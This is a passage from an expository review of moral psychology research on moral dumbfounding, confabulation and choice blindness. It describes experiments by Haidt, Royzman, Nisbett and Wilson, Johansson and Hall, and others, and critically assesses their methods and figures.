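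| Anyone who admits to having no reason, or offers only "it's wrong" or "it's incest" | 27% | 58% in the 2017 interviews; 43% and 28% on computers |
| Anyone who admits to having no reason | 18% | 32% in the 2017 interviews; 25% and 16% on computers |
| The same, leaving out people who stated and accepted a norm, or a harm principle that they applied consistently | 14% | 9% in the study of 111 |
| The same, leaving out everyone who accepted a reason about harm or norms | 2% | 0% and 2% in the two smaller 2020 studies |

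The figure in the bottom row is close to Royzman's 1.9%, even though the two groups used different procedures and drew opposite conclusions. They mostly agree about how people answer but disagree about which answers count as dumbfounding.

Dumbfounding in the strict sense is rare, at 2%, mainly because few people condemn the act without some belief that would support the verdict, and less because people are good at finding reasons. Only 25 of the 502 participants called the act wrong while accepting neither kind of reason. Nine of those 25 said they couldn't think of a reason, so dumbfounding is fairly common in this group, although 25 people are too few for a precise estimate.

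### China, India and the Middle East and North Africa

Until 2023, all the direct evidence on dumbfounding came from Western samples. McHugh and colleagues then gave the computer task to people from China, India, and several other countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). To avoid giving offence, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories in the MENA survey with two milder ones. In one, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, and then doesn't. In the other, a family eats its dog after a car kills it.

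The table shows how many people said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. The two Western groups are from the 2017 studies.

| Sample | Heinz | Trolley | Incest | Cannibalism | Other stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish college students (72) | 18% | 19% | 25% | 19% | |
| Online, probably mostly American (101) | 12% | 16% | 16% | 19% | |
| China (42) | 19% | 21% | 17% | 31% | |
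| China, second group (123) | | | | 38% | |
| India (181) | 11% | 26% | 18% | 24% | |
| Mostly MENA (253) | 12% | 19% | | | Promise 9%, dog 16% |

Some people in the MENA survey skipped stories, and the rates are one to four percentage points higher among those who answered. Across the new samples, 256 people gave the dumbfounded answer at least once. The paper reports this as almost half of 513 participants, but its samples add up to 599, so the share is 43%. Nearly all participants were students or graduates, and those in the Indian and MENA samples answered in English, so the results may not hold for the wider population in any of these places.

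Royzman and colleagues had expected dumbfounding to be especially hard to find in more traditional societies, where people accept a wider range of moral reasons, such as respect for authority or natural law. The 2023 studies found it about as common there as in the West. But they counted everyone who admitted to having no reason and did not check what else those people believed, so the result doesn't refute Royzman and colleagues.

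The results for the trolley story raise a doubt about the measure. This story most often dumbfounded people in the Indian and MENA samples, although it involves no sexual or food taboo and the harm is obvious, since Paul kills a man. Anyone who thinks he acted wrongly can give that as a reason. When a quarter of the Indian participants said they couldn't think of a reason, many probably meant that they couldn't think of one that survived the rebuttals they had just read.

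McHugh and colleagues consider a similar worry, that people might choose this answer because they lack confidence in their reasons. They reply that someone who concedes the argument but keeps the judgment still fits the definition of dumbfounding. That is fair, but losing an argument is much less surprising than never having had a reason, because a clever opponent can leave most people without an answer even on questions they have thought about carefully.

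### Why people run out of reasons

Haidt argues that people feel a flash of revulsion at incest and know intuitively that it is wrong. Arguments about contraception don't remove the revulsion, so people still judge incest wrong. The interviews fit this account well, since the incest and cannibalism stories dumbfounded many people and the Heinz story dumbfounded nobody. The computer tasks fit it less well. Among the Irish students, the rate of dumbfounding was only seven percentage points higher for incest than for Heinz, and the difference between the stories was not statistically significant. McHugh suggests that the interviews produced bigger differences because people had to think harder in them, but if the differences came from gut feelings, one would not expect harder thinking to increase them.

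Royzman's third study also counts against disgust as the explanation. Students who felt more disgusted were more likely to condemn the siblings, but disgust no longer predicted their verdicts once the researchers took into account whether the students thought the relationship would suffer. However, the researchers measured disgust about six weeks after the students gave their verdicts and asked only about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, so they could easily have missed a milder feeling that something was off.

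A second explanation is that people think the act is harmful or dangerous, and the interview discourages them from saying so. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson, whose arguments Royzman and colleagues tested, calls the contraception a "red herring" because the real danger is that Julie and Mark will ruin their relationship as siblings. It was reckless to risk that, even if things turned out well. Similarly, if people learned what Jennifer had done with a donated body, fewer of them might donate.

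People also can't easily set aside what they know about the world just because a story or a researcher tells them to. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The researchers then completely discredited the evidence, but participants kept judging as if the link were real.

People can also come to believe an act is harmful because they judge it wrong. Kurt Gray and colleagues found that people quickly see harm in supposedly victimless acts, such as covering a Bible with feces. Gray takes this to show that perceptions of harm underlie moral judgment. Royzman and colleagues allow that some of their students may have inferred harm because they already thought the siblings had done wrong, but reply that these students still had a reason. That is true, but it would have been a post-hoc reason,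 and rationalists need reasons that helped produce the judgment. Royzman's surveys asked about harm only after people had judged, so they can't show which kind of reason the students had.

Jacobson also argues that people can condemn the siblings without mentioning harm, for example because they think incest breaks a moral rule or the siblings showed bad character. Royzman and colleagues found something similar when they asked 26 students about the woman who cleans a bathroom with her country's flag. Only 27% thought she had done something morally wrong, and those who did readily gave a reason that didn't involve harming anyone, which was that the flag stands for the nation's history and deserves respect.

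Haidt's later work makes it harder to dismiss such reasons. His moral foundations theory includes purity among people's basic moral concerns, and his questionnaire measures it partly by asking whether people should avoid disgusting acts that harm nobody. Someone who says yes has a principle that could apply to Julie and Mark, but the interviewer in the 2000 study told people that being disgusting doesn't make an act wrong. The cockroach task has a similar problem, because finding a drink revolting is a good reason to refuse it.

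But if any rule counts as a reason, dumbfounding becomes almost impossible by definition, because nearly every verdict can be restated as a rule. The rule "incest is wrong" adds little to the verdict "what they did was wrong". Asking why the rule holds would be more informative. Royzman and colleagues asked this of the students who thought that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong, and 71% of the answers appealed to bad consequences for people in general. These students may therefore object to incest because of harm. They can accept that Julie and Mark hurt nobody and still think that a rule against incest prevents a great deal of harm.

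Alternatively, people may have reasons but lack the time or attention to find them. McHugh's thesis reports seven experiments on this and related ideas. In some, participants did another task that took up their attention. In others, the researchers tried to make reasons easier to find, for example by encouraging people to consider the story from a distance. McHugh concluded that the evidence for these explanations was weak.

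McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose instead that people learn to classify acts as right or wrong by doing it repeatedly until it becomes automatic, much as a frequent traveller learns what to pack in a suitcase. People pick up reasons for many of these judgments by arguing about them, but they rarely argue about taboos, so they get little practice in explaining why they judge those acts wrong. When someone mentions incest, people usually say that it is wrong, perhaps with a look of disgust, and change the subject. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults.

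On this account, dumbfounding shouldn't be limited to morality, and McHugh and colleagues cite experiments in which people struggled to explain why they had classified an imaginary creature as a cat or not a cat. The 2023 paper adds that a general learning process should produce dumbfounding in every population, and presents its results as support. But those results hardly favour this theory over Haidt's, which would also lead us to expect people everywhere to have intuitions they can't defend. The high rates for the trolley story are also hard to explain if people are dumbfounded because they never discuss taboos. A more informative experiment would be to have some people discuss the reasons for a taboo over several weeks, and then test whether they had become harder to dumbfound.

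If people do learn moral judgments this way, someone who can't defend a judgment may have learned it from people who could. The rule against incest might protect families even if most people who follow it have never thought about why. So being unable to give a reason is poor evidence that a person's judgment is arbitrary, or that they don't care about what the rule protects.

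## Confabulation: sincere explanations that miss the cause

Dumbfounded people admit that they have no reason. More often, people asked why they did something have an answer ready and believe it, even if it is a confabulation. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people often overlook influences that don't seem like reasons, such as where an item lies on a table, but can be quite accurate about how much weight they gave to features they were deliberately comparing.

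### Plausible theories in place of observation

By the mid-1970s, several psychologists had proposed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, saw a problem with this. If people can't observe how they reach their judgments, they should have nothing to say when asked how they did. People asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name do tend to say that it simply came to them, but they talk fluently about why they took a job or like a friend.

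Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a response by working out what would plausibly cause it, using theories mostly learned from their culture. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies hadn't come. His answer could well be correct, but apart from that check, he would have reached it the same way as a stranger guessing.

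Their best-known evidence came from a consumer survey in which passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. Of the 52 participants, 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% the next pair, 31% the third and 40% the pair on the far right, according to Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 report. People gave reasons such as the knit, weave or sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, almost everyone said no. In a similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, participants also favoured the one on the right.

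People also make the opposite mistake and blame things that had no effect. Students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. In both cases people gave the answer one would expect if they were relying on plausibility, since noise obviously might spoil a film, while position has no effect on quality as far as most people know.

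Nisbett and Wilson ran several such studies and found that people were almost never accurate. They admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Some people may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Another problem is that the same response can have several causes. In one study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named examples of various things. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They hardly ever mentioned the word pair as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". But on average across eight such pairs, memorizing the words only raised the share of people who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. About half of those who gave it would presumably have done so anyway, so some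 of their explanations may have been correct.

### Can observers guess just as well?

If people explain their own behaviour with shared theories, outsiders with the same theories should explain it equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a woman's long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was said to be attractive, to have an excellent academic record, to have spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and to have been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant in four ways and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application estimated how each fact would influence their own judgement of her.

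The table shows how closely the participants' explanations matched the observers' guesses and the actual effects. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What participants rated | Match with observers' guesses | Match with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

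Participants were highly accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, where it is common knowledge that a good academic record should count. Observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, neither group had much idea what had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

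That is a good standard, but this experiment was a poor way to apply it. Each correlation is based on the average answers for only five facts. Each woman also read just one version of the application, so the researchers couldn't tell how a fact had affected her. If the spilled coffee made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so correctly, their answers would cancel out in the averages. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite several later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

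### Split-brain patients and memory disorders

Researchers can be much surer of what caused a choice in a few neurological patients than in healthy people, where they have to infer the cause from averages. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere then receives visual information mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

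In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to pick related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, which is useful for clearing snow. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, could see the shovel but had not seen the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

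In another test, Gazzaniga showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up to leave and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of a person's behaviour by finding a story to fit it.

These are the clearest cases of confabulation, because the researchers supplied the cause themselves and knew that the half of the brain giving the explanation had no access to it. The patients showed no sign of guessing when they gave their explanations. But split-brain patients don't confabulate about everything. When asked about something that appeared only on their left, they often say they saw nothing. P.S. had to explain something he could see his own hand doing, which is closer to the position of a shopper who has just picked some stockings.

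Healthy people's two hemispheres share information, so these people don't have the particular gap in knowledge that P.S. filled with a story. The patients were also few and had suffered from epilepsy for years before surgery. Their behaviour shows that a person can explain an action sincerely and fluently without knowing its cause, but it doesn't show how often this happens in people with intact brains. Researchers need to test healthy people to find that out, and Gazzaniga's interpreter is best treated as a hypothesis about what those tests might find.

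Neurologists first used "confabulation" for false memories that some patients report without meaning to deceive anyone. Confabulation is common in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by heavy drinking and vitamin deficiency, and after some injuries to the front of the brain. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say he took a business trip yesterday. The neurologist Armin Schnider describes a woman who insisted on leaving hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. Schnider thinks such patients fail to filter out memories that have nothing to do with the present.

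Healthy people rarely do anything like that. In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished these spontaneous false memories from the smaller errors that patients make when someone tests their memory. He found that healthy people made similar small errors when recalling a story a week after hearing it. This suggests that filling gaps in a weak memory is normal. It is less relevant to the stockings study, because the shoppers knew which pair they had picked but were wrong about why they had picked it.

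### What people can be expected to report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that psychologists had grouped together very different kinds of report. People who think aloud while solving a problem mostly voice what is already in their short-term memory, and these reports can be reliable. People can't recall what they never paid attention to, so if a researcher asks about it, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports that critics of introspection cite.

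They also distrust general questions after a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people piece together an answer from whatever they remember. Specific answers are more convincing. Someone who says only that they solved a puzzle in stages may be guessing, but if they can immediately describe stages that fit the other evidence, they probably remember them.

None of this contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's results. The shoppers had no reason to think about position while they were choosing, so Ericsson and Simon's account also implies that they had to infer its effect. The two pairs of authors differ mainly in their advice to social scientists. Nisbett and Wilson warn that asking people what influenced them may be misleading, while Ericsson and Simon recommend asking people about things they had in mind, preferably at the time.

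Newell and Shanks make a bolder claim, that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions at all. They argue that a fair test of awareness should meet four requirements:

- Reliability: the answers shouldn't depend on things that had no effect on the decision, such as a wish to look good.
- Relevance: the researcher should ask about the information that people actually used.
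- Immediacy: the researcher should ask during the decision or very soon afterwards.
- Sensitivity: people should have the same cues in front of them as when they decided, so that they have the best chance of remembering.

In their view, the stockings study fails on relevance. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose they compared each pair with the last one and preferred the new pair if it was no worse. Since the pairs were identical, they would end up choosing the one on the right. They would be correct to say they chose by quality and to deny that they chose by position. Similarly, someone who sees flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't been unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

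This shows that the shoppers *could* have known how they were deciding, but Newell and Shanks have no evidence that the shoppers used such a rule. The rule also doesn't explain why people saw a better weave in one of four identical pairs. A 2025 article, *Telling Just What We Know*, defends the shoppers on similar grounds, arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people might be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that process. Even if this is right, we learn little from the shoppers' answers, because the position of the stockings on the table predicts their choices better than their stated reasons do.

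The four requirements make more difference in studies of expert judgment. In one early study, 13 stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to various facts about a company. Their answers correlated only 0.34 with the weights that best explained their decisions. But people in such studies often have to sum up many judgments in a single set of numbers at the end. Clare Harries and her colleagues gave doctors an easier test, ten months after the doctors had made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts, one showing the weights implied by their own decisions and the others showing those of colleagues. When asked to pick the three charts most like their own way of deciding, 48% of the doctors included the right one, compared with 25% expected by chance.

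Nisbett and Wilson suggested that experts seem to know how they judge only because they remember the rules they were taught. That can't easily explain this result, because the other charts also came from doctors. Still, about half of the doctors failed to recognize their own decisions.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. They agree that the evidence is only as good as the test of awareness, but argue that the mind's structure makes it likely that people will sometimes use information they can't report. A flawed test can't show whether people were aware of what influenced them.

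### Guided interviews

Perhaps people explain their choices poorly because nobody has helped them remember how they chose. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested this by repeating the choice blindness experiment with thirty students and swapped photographs of faces. After most swaps, the interviewer just asked why the student had chosen the face. But for one swap per student, the interviewer first left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall making the choice.

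The interviewer never asked "why" in these longer interviews, because that question tends to make people justify themselves. Instead, students tried to recall the moment they saw the faces, including the sound of the interviewer's voice. The interviewer asked what they had looked at first, what had happened next and how they knew they had decided. If a student began to generalize, the interviewer led them back to that choice. One student described laying one face over the other in her mind like tracing paper. Others had imagined talking to each woman and noticed how they felt.

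Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% without one. These totals include swaps that students mentioned only later, sometimes after the researchers had explained the trick. Counting only the swaps noticed immediately, the rates were 32% with the interview and 10% without. The difference is large by either measure, and striking because the guided students had gone much longer without seeing the photograph.

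However, a student only has to remember the face to detect a swap. That memory being reliable doesn't show that the students' descriptions of how they chose were probably reliable too, as Petitmengin and colleagues argue it does. A shopper could remember exactly which stockings she chose, and even the order in which she looked at them, without knowing that their position had affected her choice. The study had no independent measure of what caused the choices. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped and hoped that students would notice, although the team checked the recordings for hints about the faces. The interviews seem to help people recall an experience in detail, and the next step would be to test whether they also help people name a cause that an experimenter has secretly controlled.

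### Comparing what people say with what they choose

Johansson et al. (2006) complain in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that the debate over Nisbett and Wilson soon stalled and left almost everyone confused. Better statistical models have since made it easier to estimate what a particular person's choices depend on. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used them in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* to check each person's explanations individually.

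Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, the quality of the kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single feature, treating every feature they cared about as equally important, and noting which home was better on a feature but not by how much. The researchers worked out from the 100 choices how much weight each person had probably given each feature and which shortcuts they had probably used, and compared this with the person's answers. They ran the experiment twice with homes and once with real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

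To find out whether people were just guessing from their own behaviour, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer, who tried to work out the weights and shortcuts. They paid only the observers extra for accurate answers.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
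| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who identified all their shortcuts correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Participants knew their own weights well, and clearly better than observers who had seen all their choices. Observers could still work out a good deal from the choices alone, especially for homes. But the participants' advantage is hard to explain if they were only applying theories that everyone shares. They might have had private theories about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home". Morris and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate.

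The researchers described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80. The scientists therefore underestimated how well people know what they care about. They were more accurate about how well people know their method of choosing, as their prediction of 36% for shortcuts was almost exactly right.

Accuracy varied widely between people, and some did worse than chance. People who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others, so confidence in one's self-knowledge seems to be a poor guide to how well people know themselves.

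The experiment made self-knowledge easier than it often is in life. A table listed the features, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. All nine features were sensible reasons to want a home or a film. Nobody had to say whether an option's position on the screen had influenced them, so people could do very well and still miss the kind of influence that misled the shoppers.

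Farber (2026), a student thesis, found much less self-knowledge about food. 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied in nine features, then ranked the features by importance. Only 12.9% of them ranked first the feature that had mattered most in their choices, barely more than the 11% expected from picking at random. This may partly be because 27 choices were too few to measure what people actually cared about, since Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed a large number of choices to estimate a person's weights accurately. People may also like to think that they choose food for its nutritional value. Still, the high figures for homes may not hold for other kinds of choice.

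### When explanations are likely to be right

People are most likely to explain a judgment correctly when its cause caught their attention and seems like a good reason, and when there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson, who give this example, expect accuracy to fall with time, because people forget what was present at the time of the judgment and rely more on stock explanations.

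They also expect people to overlook some causes, such as the order or position in which options appear, or something that didn't happen. For example, a man may feel that a colleague dislikes him without realizing that he feels this way because she never says hello. People also tend to look for causes as big as their effects. Insomniacs blame their sleeplessness on stress or anxiety and overlook an overheated room. They rarely discover their mistake because they can usually point to some stress.

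The hiring director who chose Tim over Arya is poorly placed, by all these standards, to know why she did. She wasn't looking for a bias, she would not accept it as a reason, and Tim's experience gave her a respectable alternative. The man who saw a stranger kick a dog is much better placed to know the cause of his reaction.

People can know what they care about without knowing what caused a particular choice. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. A shopper who is wrong about the stockings in front of her can still be right about what she likes, as Sylvia was about brightness. Morris and colleagues mainly tested whether people know what they care about, by comparing their answers with a pattern across 100 choices. Someone could describe that pattern accurately and still be wrong about why she chose a particular home.

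Even that pattern shows only what influenced people's choices, which may differ from what they would endorse, as it does for the hiring director. The two rarely differ when people choose rented homes, because few people are ashamed of wanting a big kitchen. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate about social choices, where they may prefer not to know or admit their biases.

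## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice with an option or answer they did not choose, then asks them why they chose it. This makes confabulation easier to study, because researchers don't need to know what caused the real choice. In the early experiments, most people did not mention the swap and explained the substitute as if they had picked it. Later experiments show that some people who don't mention a swap have noticed it, so it is unclear how many people in the early experiments mistook the substitute for their own choice.

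### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card and explained the choice while looking at the face they had rejected.

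Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. They reported 46 of 354 swaps immediately, or 13%. People reported more swaps when they had unlimited time, but even those who also saw the less similar pairs reported no more than 27%. Across the whole experiment, the similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often people reported a swap.

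Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, beginning with what people had thought of the experiment. They then explained the trick and let anyone who said they had noticed something like it pick out the photographs they suspected. Including the swaps people identified at this stage raised the total to only 26%, even though the researchers counted correct picks from people who also picked out photographs that had not been swapped.

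Before explaining the trick, the researchers described an experiment like this one to participants as if it were hypothetical. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would spot the swaps.

The same group found similar results with other kinds of choice. Johansson et al. describe a supermarket experiment in which shoppers compared two jams or two teas, chose one and then sampled it again. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers detected at most a fifth of the swaps immediately and fewer than half in total.

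### Reasons for the face they rejected

The 2005 participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had left alone, so the researchers could compare these explanations with those for swapped choices. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no differences. Participants were no more likely to laugh or have nothing to say after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations.

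A few kinds of explanation show whether a person made up the reason or remembered it. If someone picks a blond woman, receives a photograph of the dark-haired woman he rejected and says he chose her for her dark hair, he must have made up the reason on the spot. If someone holding a photograph of a solemn face says she chose the woman because she smiled, she must be remembering her real choice. Other explanations, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either photograph.

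Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also confabulate about their real choices, since they explain them in much the same way as choices they did not make. But the explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, roughly the length of "She has nice eyes and a friendly smile", so any difference between the two kinds would be hard to detect.

In 2006, Johansson et al. therefore collected longer explanations from 80 new participants. They encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, and these explanations averaged 97 words. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, counting different types of word and using software to compare meaning. They again found very few differences.

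Even so, two explanations can sound alike and have different origins. Suppose a man usually chooses faces for their big eyes. He might correctly give that reason for a real choice, then give it again for a swapped one because it is what he usually likes. His second explanation would describe his taste accurately, even though it was wrong about that choice. The researchers conclude only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision. They had hoped to find clear differences between explanations of real and swapped choices, which would have helped them recognize confabulation elsewhere.

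### A survey that reverses moral answers

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people probably don't care much which of two strangers is more attractive. They suggested testing whether people would also accept a swapped answer to a moral question. Hall and colleagues did this in 2012 with 160 people walking through a park.

Participants rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). For 81 people, these were general principles, for example about whether an act can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The other 79 rated related issues that were then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave. The survey had two pages on a clipboard, and the first page could change:

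1. The researchers printed reversed versions of some statements on the first page, then covered them with a lightly glued slip of paper carrying the originals.
2. When the participant finished the page and folded it over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there.
3. When the participant turned back, the reversed statements were next to the ratings they had given to the originals.

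Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to. Participants read three of their answers aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explained them. The experimenter also summed up each answer in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", which gave people a clear opportunity to object.

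The researchers counted a swap as corrected if the participant objected, changed the rating or later said something had felt wrong. They left out 36 neutral answers, which mean the same thing when reversed, and 13 trials in which the trick failed. The table shows how many of the remaining swaps participants corrected.

| | Corrected at once | Corrected afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
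| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| All | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.2% |

The 4.4% in the bottom row is probably a mistake, since the other figures imply about 6%. The text of the paper also gives 8% instead of 10.6% for principles corrected afterwards. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result. Participants accepted about half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of their two. Hardly anyone suspected a trick, and those who corrected an answer assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

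People were more likely to correct a swap if they had given a more extreme rating. But even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they failed to correct 31% of the swaps, which turned complete agreement into complete disagreement or the reverse. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at correcting swaps. Political activists corrected more swaps than other activists when the statements were about current issues instead of principles, presumably because they had already taken a position on those issues.

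Hall and colleagues also tested whether people who accepted a reversed answer argued for it. Three raters read transcripts and judged where each speaker stood on the nine-point scale, without knowing the original answer. For accepted swaps, the raters' judgments correlated at 0.71 with the reversed answers. For unaltered answers, the correlation with the real answer was 0.59. Participants therefore adopted the strength of the reversed answer as well as its direction. Someone moved from 1 to 9 tended to argue more forcefully than someone moved from 4 to 6. Fifty-three percent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer so clearly that all three raters agreed.

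One explanation is that people looked at the number on the page and argued for it, whether or not it was theirs. If they also do this with their real answers, people asked to explain a rating they have just given will mostly defend it.

Some participants may also have partly agreed with both versions of a statement. For example, a thoughtful person could find something right both in the principle that what is morally permissible should be similar in different societies and in its reversal, that it should vary between them. Participants rated only one version, so the study can't show how often this happened. This explanation is less convincing for the statements about surveillance, where the reversal changed whether a policy should be forbidden or permitted.

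Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people who accept a reversal have no real opinion, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no opinion on the biggest moral controversies in the news. They suggest that many people's moral attitudes are flexible, and that this may be reasonable on questions as complicated as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On this view, a rating may be closer to a constructed preference, formed when the person is asked, than to a fixed opinion that the survey records.

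The results fit the claim in Haidt's social intuitionist model that people find arguments for whatever verdict they already have, but if those verdicts came from strong gut feelings, a reversed answer ought to feel wrong. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* describes an attempt to reconcile the results with the model. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and saw the opposite of their answer. Half saw it while rereading, and half only after they had finished. The researchers expected the second group to reject the reversed answer more often, because they had time to have the original intuition again first, but the groups did not differ. One null result isn't strong evidence against Haidt, since people may have felt that the answer was wrong but trusted what looked like their own earlier judgment.

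### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Moore and Haggard also objected that participants might suspect a swap but not want to tell the experimenter. Johansson et al. replied that they had tested almost 500 people and that many were astonished to learn what had happened. It would also be odd for people who had noticed a swap to keep quiet and then claim, as 84% had in 2005, that they would notice one.

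Hall and colleagues make a similar case for the moral survey. Participants could take as long as they liked and correct an answer without embarrassment, because everyone sometimes misreads a form. Afterwards, the researchers asked in general terms whether anything had seemed strange, then showed people the trick and asked whether they had suspected it. They argue that this last question, if anything, encourages people to say yes, because saying yes lets them avoid admitting that they argued against their own view.

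Surprise at the explanation is only indirect evidence, though, since someone could have noticed the wrong picture and still be surprised that the researchers had swapped it on purpose. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, the psychologist Pablo Grassi and three co-workers looked for covert detection, or noticing a swap without reporting it. In one computer experiment, 41 people guessed which of two colour photographs had received the higher rating in a competition. In the other, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white.

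Each participant made 30 choices and had to explain 16 of them. For eight of those, the computer displayed the picture the person had rejected. The picture stayed on screen for five seconds before they had to speak, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

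| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps that people identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Other pairs that people wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |
| Swaps that people neither reported nor identified | 7% | 26% |

The results for photographs are strong evidence of covert detection. Ten of the 41 participants didn't mention any swaps while explaining their choices, but later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them even though they knew they hadn't chosen it. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps ("Huh? I did not choose that") but explained the choices anyway. Most participants who reported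 only some swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

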